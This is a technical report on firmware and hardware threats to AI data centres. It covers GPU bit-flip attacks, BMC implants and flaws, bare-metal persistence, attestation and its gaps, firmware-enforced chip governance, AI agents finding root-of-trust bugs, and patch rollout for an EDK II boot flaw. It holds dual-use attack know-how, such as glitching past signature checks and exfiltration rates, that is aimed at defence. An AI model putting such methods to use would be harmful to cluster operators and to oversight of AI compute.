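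Very small changes to the data in a GPU's memory can damage a model. Researchers showed this in 2025 with GPUHammer, an attack on memory chips that doesn't involve firmware. It reads some parts of a GPU's memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring parts flip. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, flipped bits cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting memory, which can slow the GPU down.

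The effect is this large because of how computers store numbers. AI models often store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for an exponent that sets the number's scale. If the top exponent bit flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 32,768, which can make the weights around it negligible.

An operator would quickly notice a model that was right less than 1% of the time. Eclypsium's kind of attack is harder to spot because the model still answers most questions normally, but the attacker has to find out which weights to change to get the answers they want, which probably requires a copy of the model to experiment on.

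Changing a model in memory leaves the stored file untouched, so checking the file's hash wouldn't reveal the attack. Reloading the model would undo the change until the firmware made it again. Values altered during training would be saved with the model and appear in every later copy. That would make training the better target, but controlling the result looks much harder, because later training might cancel a small change and a large one would probably cause a sudden jump in the model's error rate. Eclypsium's demonstration and GPUHammer both changed finished models.

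Crude sabotage of training would be easier. Large clusters already suffer from faulty chips that occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. Malicious firmware that did the same could waste weeks of computing time while engineers searched for a broken part.

### Disabling many machines

There is evidence that attackers have used malicious BMC firmware to destroy data. In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the firmware of iLO, the BMC in HP servers. The company had been investigating cases at Iranian organisations since 2020. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the implant wiped a server's disks repeatedly, at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled everything would lose it all again.

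iLOBleed also interfered with updates. When an administrator tried to install new iLO firmware, the implant showed a fake upgrade and then displayed the new version number. The forgery had a flaw, because HP had changed the look of its interface and the fake screens didn't match. An administrator who simply read the version number would have thought the server was up to date.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or shown how they got the implant onto the servers. Amnpardaz thought the implant's cost suggested the kind of group that states back, and found it odd that such a group would use it to wipe disks, which draws attention. An HPE support reply in HPE Community's *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) says that HPE patched the underlying flaw in 2017. If the attackers used that flaw, a server updated at any time in the three years before the first known cases would have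 been safe.

CVE-2024-54085 is the best evidence that attackers are still interested in BMCs. This flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware let someone on the network become a BMC's administrator without a password. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and on 25 June CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

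CISA didn't say who the victims were or what the attackers did. Eclypsium says attackers could use the flaw to change the firmware, damage hardware with excessive voltage, or restart servers in an endless loop that the operator can't stop remotely, among other things, but these are possibilities rather than reported incidents. Eclypsium also thinks MegaRAC is "likely" in use in AI infrastructure, which is probably right given how many server makers use it.

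AI clusters are unusually easy to disrupt because a large training run has thousands of GPUs working in step and regularly exchanging results. The failure of one server can stop all of them until the operator replaces the server and restarts from the last checkpoint. An attacker who had secretly installed malicious firmware on hundreds of BMCs could trigger it on all of them at once.

Recovery could be slow if the firmware no longer starts. Suppose a technician needs half an hour to open each server and reprogram a chip by hand. A thousand servers would take 500 hours, or more than a working week for a team of ten. If the attack damaged the hardware, the operator would also have to wait for parts.

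Some attacks require less access than a BMC login. NVIDIA's bulletin on the Hopper servers also lists CVE-2024-0141, a flaw in the GPU's own firmware. A customer with ordinary access to a rented GPU could have used it to cause an unrecoverable GPU failure, and GBHackers reports that firmware version 1.6.0 fixed it. Exploiting a similar flaw in a controller for the B300's ConnectX-8 network hardware requires administrator access, and Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) rates it low severity.

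Gladstone AI's sources also described an attempt to disable an AI data centre by attacking one component. The attempt failed, but according to TIME, success would have taken the whole site offline for months. According to Gladstone's report, a $20,000 attack could stop a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone removed the details from the public version, and much of the discussion is about generators and transformers, so the component may be unrelated to server firmware.

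### Staying on a rented server

Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, a service called bare metal. When one customer leaves, the company erases the disks and gives the machine to the next. In 2018 Eclypsium tested whether IBM's SoftLayer cloud also cleaned the firmware, and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a server with a Supermicro BMC and recorded its serial number. They changed a single bit inside a comment in the BMC's firmware, which didn't affect how it worked, and installed the altered image. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and rented others from a different customer account until they got the same one back.

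IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware remained. The BMC's logs from the previous rental were also intact, and its main administrator password hadn't changed. For the price of a short rental, an attacker could have installed a back door instead of changing a comment.

IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it at 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating seems more justified, because a BMC has more control over a server than its operating system does. The researchers made their test easier by choosing a data centre with few servers of that type, so that they could find theirs again. An attacker who didn't care which customer got the server next wouldn't need to find it again. IBM announced that it would reinstall the firmware on every BMC before passing a server on to another customer.

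Cloudborne worked because the BMC accepted an altered image that Supermicro hadn't signed. A BMC that checks signatures properly would have refused it, although the Supermicro flaws of 2025 let altered images through again on newer boards. The provider also has to clean every part that has its own firmware, since Eclypsium warns that drives and network cards could hide an implant too. Reinstalling firmware isn't always enough, because an infected BMC can fake the update, as iLOBleed did by reporting a successful upgrade that hadn't happened.

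The risk is greater for AI because GPUs are commonly rented as bare metal. Customers want the full speed of the hardware, and a server that one company used for an experiment last month may hold another company's unreleased model today. There is no public case of firmware being used to spy on the next customer of a GPU cloud, but some of these clouds have left their BMCs open to attack. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (July 2026) reported that Lava researchers had checked two BMCs at an American company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and allows such testing. Both were reachable from the internet, and the researchers worked out both passwords, which still followed the factory pattern. The provider then closed the gap. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that HD Moore of runZero found BMCs with no password on servers with a million dollars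 of GPUs.

### Why no AI cluster is known to have received tampered firmware

As of early December 2026, there is no known public case of a vendor's update channel delivering tampered firmware to an AI cluster. Attackers have exploited BMC flaws, planted an implant in ordinary servers and tampered with updates for ordinary software, but there are no reports of an attack combining these in an AI data centre. Such an attack could have gone undetected, because few security products can inspect a BMC's firmware and a careful attacker would avoid anything as noticeable as wiping disks.

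There are also good reasons why the attack may not have happened. An attacker inside Corvane's build system could get malicious firmware onto every CV-10, but the BMC and GPUs next to the card wouldn't accept firmware signed by Corvane. They check for other companies' keys, often with their own roots of trust. The malicious firmware would have to do its damage from the card, and servers can limit this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of memory each device can access.

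The attacker also has to write firmware that works on one particular model and version, without a test cluster that matches the victim's. If the firmware crashes, the operator will probably send the card back to Corvane, whose engineers may find the malicious code.

An attacker stealing a model must also get the data out. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte. Many BMCs have a network port that carries up to 125 megabytes a second, so the whole model could leave in about two and a quarter hours if nothing limited the traffic. If the operator limits all outgoing traffic from that part of the network to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days. At a tenth of that rate, it takes nearly four months. Operators also split large models between GPUs, so firmware in one GPU out of 72 might have access to only about 14 gigabytes of the terabyte.

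These limits do little to protect small secrets. A password or an encryption key is a few dozen bytes, and the code for a new training method may fit in a few hundred kilobytes. Malicious firmware could hide that much in ordinary traffic, and the thief might then use the password to copy the model by a faster route.

Most attackers have easier options, such as tricking or bribing an employee or attacking the operating system. Attacking firmware makes sense for someone who wants to keep access for years or reach a well-defended cluster, and who has the money and patience to do it. A few governments' intelligence services fit that description. The attackers behind ShadowHammer infected tens of thousands of ASUS computers to reach about 600, so some groups have already put in that kind of effort for a small number of targets. AI agents may also reduce the effort required, since they can help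 with the technical work.

To guard against this threat, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes special data centers that would meet Security Level 5. This is the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights and is meant to withstand the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified.

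A diode could stop an implant from sending anything back along the channel that carries questions in. But the facility still has to send answers out, so the outgoing path needs very strict control. RAND thinks operators could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. It doesn't suggest them for everyone, because they have limited connections, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software leaves fewer updates for an attacker to tamper with, but known flaws could also stay in place for longer.

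### Rules for AI chips that depend on signing keys

Some researchers want to use firmware to enforce rules on AI. Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a proposal for chips that can prove how they have or haven't been used. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. Two countries might use such chips to check an agreement limiting the size of training runs, without showing each other their models.

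The full design adds a guarantee processor, which monitors an AI chip's work and checks it against the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. For some uses, the enclosure should permanently disable the chip if someone tries to break in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding these parts to the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI work.

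Changing the firmware would be much faster and could work on chips companies have already bought. A simple version would make a chip stop unless it regularly received permission from its manufacturer or a regulator. The regulator could withhold permission until auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules. The owner couldn't just delete the restriction, because secure boot and rollback protection would stop the chip from running altered or older firmware.

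Using firmware to restrict what chips can do would depend on the security of the manufacturer's signing key. Today, someone who steals the key can attack the chips' owners. If firmware enforced a restriction, a thief could also sign a version without it and remove the restriction from every chip that accepts the update. A hostile government could use the key to sign firmware that shuts down another country's chips. The manufacturer would need to protect the key against more people with stronger motives, and governments might pressure it to use the key on their behalf.

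Cluster operators normally want signature checks to work because the checks protect them. An owner who wants to escape a rule would instead want to defeat the checks, and would have the chips in a private building, with plenty of time to work on them. Petrie and Aarne warn about glitching, in which someone disturbs a chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature so that an unauthorized firmware image passes. Only some chips have protections against this.

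One proposal for avoiding reliance on a single key is to share control. A chip would accept a change to the rules only if enough members of a named group had approved it, and different changes could need different approvals. If three of five members had to approve, a thief would need three keys, and no government or company could change the restriction alone.

This works only if the chip's read-only code checks the approvals. If the restriction runs as ordinary GPU firmware and the read-only code still accepts anything the manufacturer has signed, the manufacturer, or a thief with its key, could replace the program that counts the approvals. Changing the read-only code means making new chips, which loses the main advantage of a firmware update, its speed.

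Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around each AI chip, so a project might not need the main chip designer's help. A network card maker could supply the restriction instead. That would reduce dependence on one firm but make the card maker's signing key a target for governments, and a smaller company may be less able to defend it.

Shared control could also delay security fixes. If a flaw let owners bypass the restriction, the parties would have to approve the fix before anyone could install it, and a country that benefited from the flaw might refuse. Letting the manufacturer issue urgent fixes alone would avoid the delay, but one key would again be enough to change the firmware.

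## How to check which firmware is running

When an operator queries a server for its firmware version, the firmware itself supplies the number. The iLOBleed implant exploited this by displaying the new version number after a fake upgrade. A trustworthy check needs evidence that the firmware being checked can't forge. A root of trust can provide it by hashing other firmware before that firmware runs and signing the result.

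### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, final version 2018) groups its advice under protection, detection and recovery. The CV-10's signature and version checks provide protection, its second check at start-up provides detection, and the backup copy is for recovery.

The duties apply to far more than the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs as well. The guidelines grade a whole machine by what its critical devices can do, as AMI explains:

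| Grade | Protect | Detect | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Recoverable | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Resilient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every critical device has to meet the standard, so a server could lose its grade because of one weak network card. A buyer should also ask which devices the maker counted as critical.

Recovering from a backup can undo some of the protection, because the backup may still contain a flaw that the newer version fixed. An attacker might damage the newer copy on purpose to make the card fall back to the older one. The root of trust therefore has to apply the signature and version checks to the backup too.

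A device that checks itself can also be wrong, or can keep the bad news to itself. Attestation moves the judgement to another machine.

### Measuring each stage

Measured boot can run alongside secure boot. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and records the hash, which is called a measurement. The measurements show afterwards what ran, even if a bad image got past the signature check, but they don't stop it from running.

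Many servers keep this record in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip with registers that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which mixes a new measurement into the old value:

> Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ), starting from R₀ = 0

Here mᵢ is the measurement of stage i, R is the register's value, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

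Suppose the CV-10 starts in three stages: a loader, a kernel and the main firmware. Its read-only code measures the loader, the loader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the main firmware. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule instead of H. The rule multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement with altered kernel | Register |
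|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 088 | 332 | 951 | 195 |
| Main firmware | 730 | 014 | 730 | 945 |

The register ends at 014 on the genuine card and at 945 on the altered one. The loader recorded the altered kernel's hash, 951, before starting it, so the malicious code can't remove that hash from the register.

It can falsify every measurement it takes afterwards, though. Under the toy rule, it could report 799 for the main firmware and reach 014 again, because 37 × 195 + 799 = 8,014. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that does this.

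The final value doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a list of the individual measurements. A verifier, the machine that does the checking, recalculates the chain from this list, confirms that the result matches the register's value, and finds a measurement of 951 instead of the expected 088.

For ordinary start-up firmware, LVFS lets a vendor publish the register value that a release should produce, so owners can compare it with the value on their own machines.

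### Signing the measurements

The verifier can't just ask the operating system for the register's value, because an intruder may control the operating system. The root of trust has to sign the answer:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The root of trust signs the nonce and the measurements with a key that only this device holds.
3. The verifier checks the device's certificates back to the vendor's root key, and then the signature.
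4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the vendor expects for that release.

In simplified form, with M for the measurements, n for the nonce, s for the signature and pk for the device's public key, the rule is:

> accept M only if Verify(pk, H(n ‖ M), s) = true and M matches the reference values

The nonce stops an intruder from replaying a good answer recorded before an attack, but the intruder can still pass the question to a healthy machine and return that machine's answer. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the device's certificate with the operator's inventory.

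Some devices tie their signing key to the firmware. *Mjolnir* describes DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which the device combines a built-in secret with the hash of the next firmware stage to produce the key that stage will use. An altered stage gets a different key, so it can't sign as the genuine one.

### How a GB200 switch tray answers

Parts from different makers usually handle these requests through a common standard, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry group DMTF. It defines messages for fetching a device's certificates, challenging the device to prove that it holds the matching key, and collecting signed measurements. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4, but NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 network devices still use version 1.1, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation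 and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

In a GB200 switch tray, security chips called ERoTs sign measurements for the BMC, the FPGA, the start-up firmware and the two NVSwitch chips. The verifier logs in to the BMC over Redfish, and the BMC collects the signed measurements. The ERoTs' own firmware arrives in the same update packages as the firmware they check.

The BMC can withhold an ERoT's response but can't forge one. It could replay an old response if it chose the nonce. NVIDIA makes the nonce optional in the switch's own commands, and the BMC generates one if the administrator leaves it out, so operators should always supply their own.

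A TPM in the same tray measures the operating system's boot programs. It also measures some of the start-up settings, which signatures usually don't cover. The TPM's measurements aren't available through the BMC, so an operator who collects only the BMC's set will miss them.

Each ERoT measures both stored copies of its component's firmware, as well as its own firmware. According to NVIDIA, the reference values are based on the two copies being identical. An operator who keeps the previous release as a backup for a few weeks after an update should therefore expect a mismatch in the second copy. The verifier can check that copy against the previous release's values, but someone has to set this up. Otherwise, staff will get used to ignoring the alarm.

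### NVIDIA's reference values and attestation service

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), through a public service that covers GPUs, switches and network devices. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, customers can compare a GPU's evidence with these values by running a verifier locally, or they can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. A third service shows whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate used to sign a reference file.

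NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields in the verdict for whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and which versions of the driver and VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) were present.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens inside an H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. Its report has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured item. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.

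The remote service saves work, but NVIDIA collects the requester's internet address and the GPU's unique identity, so it learns which GPUs a customer has. A cluster without an internet connection would need a local verifier and its own copies of the reference files. NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing, so operators who run GPUs in ordinary mode may not be able to use it.

### What a good result can miss

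Attestation would not catch a malicious image that the vendor had signed and listed in its reference values. NVIDIA says it generates its GPU reference values "as part of the Driver and VBIOS builds". If an attacker altered the code during a build, as happened at SolarWinds, the build would produce both the malicious image and matching reference values, so every GPU would pass. Attestation works better against a stolen firmware key, because the thief's image would not match any published value unless the thief could also sign reference files.

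According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reads the version from the GPU's report and fetches the reference file for that version. If someone rolled a GPU back to an old version with a known flaw, it would then seem to pass, because it would match the reference file for that version. The verdict includes the version numbers, so an operator can prevent this by also requiring a minimum version.

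Attestation doesn't cover every part. NVIDIA's list of what a GB200 switch tray attests omits the tray's four CPLDs, which are control chips with their own update package. Some measurements have no reference value, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore them. Many of these, such as serial numbers, are harmless to ignore.

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum loaded a modified GPU driver and was surprised that attestation still succeeded. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that attestation covers the firmware the driver loads into the GPU but not the driver itself, which a separate check of the virtual machine has to cover.

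**Code that changes after start-up.** Hashing a stored image does not detect an intruder who later exploits a bug in the running firmware, because the image on the chip is still genuine. A restart may remove the intruder.

### Confidential computing inherits the gaps

Confidential computing depends on attestation. On a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the customer checks one signed statement from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys that protect its traffic only after both checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Data and model weights are then protected from the cloud provider's administrators, including on the links between GPUs.

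Gu and colleagues point out that the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine, which holds the data first and configures the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine gets past the GPU's protection too. AMD's EntrySign flaw let an administrator load false microcode, so it would also have threatened the GPUs in the same server.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the processor's side with a device they built for under $1,000 and placed between the processor and its memory. Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date, but they still extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation. The key let them sign false statements about any machine. They then presented another computer's genuine GPU attestation as their own and ran GPU work without any protection, and the checks still passed.

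The attacker needs physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against attackers who have it. A customer of a large cloud company can reasonably rely on the company's physical security. The attack is a bigger problem for someone renting GPUs from a stranger, or for two governments that want to check each other's chips.

Outsiders also have few ways to test NVIDIA's design, because most of the firmware involved is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the server and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do.

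### Open designs for roots of trust

Each ERoT measures its own firmware, but a flawed or malicious ERoT could sign a false measurement of itself. The first check on an H100 may run on a Microchip controller, according to Gu and colleagues, which adds one more supplier to trust. Three related projects publish their designs so that outsiders can look for such flaws:

- **Caliptra** is a root of trust that chip makers build into processors and accelerators for data centres. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it, and it joined the CHIPS Alliance (2022), an open hardware group. Version 2.1 supports both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithms.
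- **OpenTitan** is a separate security chip. Its first design, Earl Grey, is already in Chromebooks and will soon be in Google's data centres, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*. This German laboratory is testing the physical chip, which is worthwhile because published code can't show how well a chip resists tampering.
- **OpenPRoT** is firmware for the chip that checks a server's other components before letting them start. OpenPRoT aims to stop customers from being tied to one supplier's custom design.

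Caliptra also lets an operator add its own secret to a chip. According to the Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data centre hardware, the operator can burn random values into the chip's fuses when it arrives. The chip then derives an identity from both its factory secret and these values, so somebody who copied the factory secret before delivery couldn't impersonate the chip.

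Caliptra's founding companies don't necessarily use it in every product, so a buyer has to ask about each chip. A buyer also can't tell from the published design whether the chip in a server was made from it.

### What AI agents found in the open designs

In November 2026 *Mjolnir* tested how well AI agents can find flaws in these three projects. One agent surveys the project and lists safeguards that might look like mistakes. For example, OpenTitan's start-up code checks some values twice, so that a glitch that skips one check won't defeat both. Other agents each read one source file and propose flaws. Another merges duplicates, and a reviewer agent rejects proposals that the code doesn't support. For each remaining proposal, an agent writes a test that tries to trigger the flaw in the project's own test environment without changing the code under test.

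The researchers ran the system on about 72,000 lines of code in six parts, and the projects' maintainers judged the results:

| Code | Findings judged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, main firmware (nine runs, three AI models) | 39 | 37 |
| Caliptra, control unit | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra, identity service | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan, first updatable start-up stage | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan, chip design | 5 | 5 |
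| OpenPRoT, services | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 64 |

The maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, but some are duplicates. The 37 in the first row come from repeated runs, and the researchers didn't remove duplicates between them. The 24 that Gemini 3.8 Flash produced in three runs were in about 16 places in the code.

The word "bug" also covers missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with something else, such as physical tampering. The maintainers disagreed about how to count these. When more than one maintainer judged the same findings on Caliptra's main firmware, they agreed only 51% of the time. The researchers settled the 26 disputes by rechecking the code and counted 20 as real.

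In a second test, the researchers ran the system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra that its developers had fixed after the AI models' training ended. The system found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, while the best single agent found 7 and 12 with the same models. With Flash, the reviewer agent also rejected eight real bugs that the other agents had found. A scan that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

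Searching the five parts that had a single run cost about $407 in total, or roughly $15 per confirmed finding, not counting the maintainers' time. Three of the projects' code repositories already use the system to check proposed changes, which is the best time to catch a flaw because nobody can patch read-only code in a finished chip. Attackers can read the same public code and run similar agents on it. The researchers are withholding details of the new findings until the developers fix them.

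### Public logs of firmware releases

An attacker who steals Corvane's signing key, or forces Corvane to use it, could send a modified version 3.2 to one customer. The signature would be valid, and attestation would succeed if the attacker could also sign a reference file for that version. Every other customer would have the ordinary version, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

A transparency log makes this hard to do secretly. The vendor adds the hash of each release to a public list, whose structure lets anyone confirm that the operator hasn't changed or deleted an entry. The operator hashes the entries together in pairs, like the keys in an LMS signature, until one hash represents the whole list. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular release takes only 20 hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes, so the vendor can include it with the image.

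If the CV-10 refused any image without such a proof, the attacker would have to publish the special version's hash. Corvane's staff could compare the log with their own list of releases and notice any that weren't theirs. If Corvane were under pressure, an outsider could see two hashes for version 3.2 in the log and ask why.

| Attack | Signature check | Attestation | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
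| Image altered after signing | Refuses it | Shows a mismatch | Has no entry for it |
| Stolen key, image for one victim | Accepts it | Shows a mismatch, unless the thief can also sign reference files | Has no entry, or one that Corvane doesn't recognise |
| Corvane forced to sign an image for one victim | Accepts it | Can approve it | Has an unexplained extra entry |
| Malicious code in an ordinary release | Accepts it | Approves it | Has a normal entry |

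Google runs a log of this kind for its Pixel phones. It records official factory images, and owners can use it to check that their phone's software is among them (Google, 2023). Publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so stealing the signing key isn't enough to add an image to the log, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*. Sigsum, a general-purpose log for signatures, attaches the proof of logging to the signature so that a device can check it offline, according to FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025). It also uses witnesses, independent parties who confirm the state of the log, so that its operator can't show one list to the victim and another to everyone else.

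The LVFS log covers few server updates. No server or GPU maker is known to run a public log of its firmware. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page on the IETF wiki, describes NVIDIA's reference service as a way to request signed files and mentions no append-only log. Outsiders can download the service's list of file names, so a research group could save a copy every day and look for changes. This wouldn't reveal a file that the service gave to only one customer.

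The makers haven't publicly explained why they don't run logs. One likely reason is that they treat firmware as private. Google designed a demonstration firmware log on the assumption that vendors make their images freely available, but NVIDIA and many server makers don't. Privacy is a weak reason, because a log can hold hashes without the images. Makers also build special versions for large customers, and a log would reveal that these exist. Neither the makers nor the customers may want that.

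Somebody also has to check the log for malicious entries. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often confirm that a log is working properly but forget this step. Anyone can spot an extra entry from its hash, but they need the image itself to find out what the image does. If the log held only hashes, that work would fall to the vendor and the customer who received the image.

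## How operators test, time and stage updates

Installing a new firmware release slowly leaves servers exposed to the flaws it fixes, but installing it on every server at once may break thousands of them, because vendors sometimes ship bad releases. A malicious release would spread the same way, and the fake cPGuard update reached about 2,950 servers in 72 minutes.

In January 2018 Security Boulevard reported that Intel was investigating restarts caused by its processor patches. Later that month Intel told customers to stop installing the patches. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September updates broke some VPN connections and its October updates disabled the switch for a Windows security feature. Fixes to the start-up process are even riskier, and Microsoft has warned that they can leave a device unusable.

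GPU servers have had the same trouble. Version 1.6.0 of NVIDIA's firmware for eight-GPU Hopper servers fixed a flaw that let a customer disable a rented GPU. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*, that version also has a known fault that can make a GPU lose its internal connection to the server during start-up. The fault matters in the GPUs' protected mode, for which NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0. Customers who used that mode and promptly installed 1.6.0 to fix the flaw risked losing GPUs.

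### The network-boot flaw in EDK II

Most server makers build their UEFI firmware from EDK II, open-source code from the TianoCore project. Part of EDK II lets a server load its operating system over the network instead of from a disk, which is called PXE or network boot. Clusters often boot this way. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains that hundreds or thousands of machines may need the same software, which is easier to serve from a few central computers.

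While a server boots this way, it also listens for network error messages. EDK II copied each message into a fixed-size space in memory without properly checking that it fitted, so an oversized message could overwrite adjacent memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, scores 9.5 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needs no password but must reach the server during the short time it is booting. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an oversized message is certain to crash the boot. Running the attacker's own code also requires knowing which firmware build the server has.

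In a laboratory, Google's researchers started an unsigned operating system on a server with Secure Boot switched on. The attacker's code runs only once, but it can install something that lasts, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* cites Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, who points out that an attacker has to adapt the code to each model, version and configuration. This protects a company with forty kinds of computer, but it protects an AI cluster much less, because thousands of identical servers run the same version and an attacker has to do the work only once.

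The Hacker News and Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs* supply most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty length calculation enters the code |
| January 2024 | Researchers disclose PixieFail, nine other flaws in the same network code |
| May 2026 | Google finds the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently, from the source code alone |
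| September 2026 | AMI posts a fix in public |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November 2026 | HPE builds fixed firmware for several server families |
| January 2027 | The date on which the finders had planned to disclose the flaw |

AMI's post spoiled the plan because people can work out a flaw by reading its fix. By early December, people had published three code repositories that they said contained a working attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), though nobody had reported a real attack. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* says the flaw is likely to be used mainly by state-backed groups and large criminal gangs, since an attacker needs some access first.

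ThreatRoundup reports that TianoCore's maintainers now doubt that keeping the flaw secret was worthwhile, because someone else's AI could easily find it too. Google and Anthropic found this one about four months apart, which supports their view. Secrecy also kept operators from taking a simple precaution, turning off network boot on servers that don't need it. But the early disclosure came before operators had a fix to install. HPE released its first fixed builds 20 days after the advisory, and other makers took longer.

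### Why one fix becomes many

Before an operator can install TianoCore's fix, AMI, Insyde or Phoenix has to put it into its own product, and the server maker then has to build, test and sign firmware for each model. Reyes (2026), in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, notes that TianoCore's advisory still listed no patched version after the fix had come out in a stable release, so an operator who checked only the advisory would have thought no fix was available.

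By early December Supermicro was offering fixed firmware for some models, but for many older boards only "by request", according to ThreatRoundup. AMD referred customers to their hardware makers. Intel told Ars Technica that none of its supported products were vulnerable, but that board makers might have put the code in their own firmware. Updating the operating system's firmware package protects only virtual machines, so an administrator can install the update, see a success message and still have a vulnerable server.

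A supplier's fix can also fail to reach a vendor's firmware. CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) describes flaws that AMI said it had already fixed but that reappeared in Gigabyte's firmware.

The fix for the EDK II flaw could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes in general. HD Moore expects the flaw to remain permanently in servers that no longer get updates.

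In the meantime, operators can remove the exposure by turning off network boot on servers that can start from a local disk. If a cluster depends on network boot, they can isolate the network that delivers the operating system and filter out oversized error messages. ThreatRoundup advises against blocking all error messages, because computers use some of them to find the largest packet a route can carry.

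Hetzner, a German hosting company, told customers on 28 October to avoid restarting machines that use network boot. This was sensible because a running server isn't exposed, but an operator has to restart a server to activate new start-up firmware. Sending the update through the BMC probably helps, because the next start can then run the fixed code. If the operator instead installs the update from a maintenance system booted over the network, the server has to start once more on the old code.

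### From the vendor's package to the last server

Suppose an operator wants to install version 3.2 on a cluster full of CV-10 cards. A careful procedure looks something like this:

1. Download the package from Corvane's portal or the server maker's, and never from a forum or a link in an email. This avoids impostors but not a break-in at the portal.
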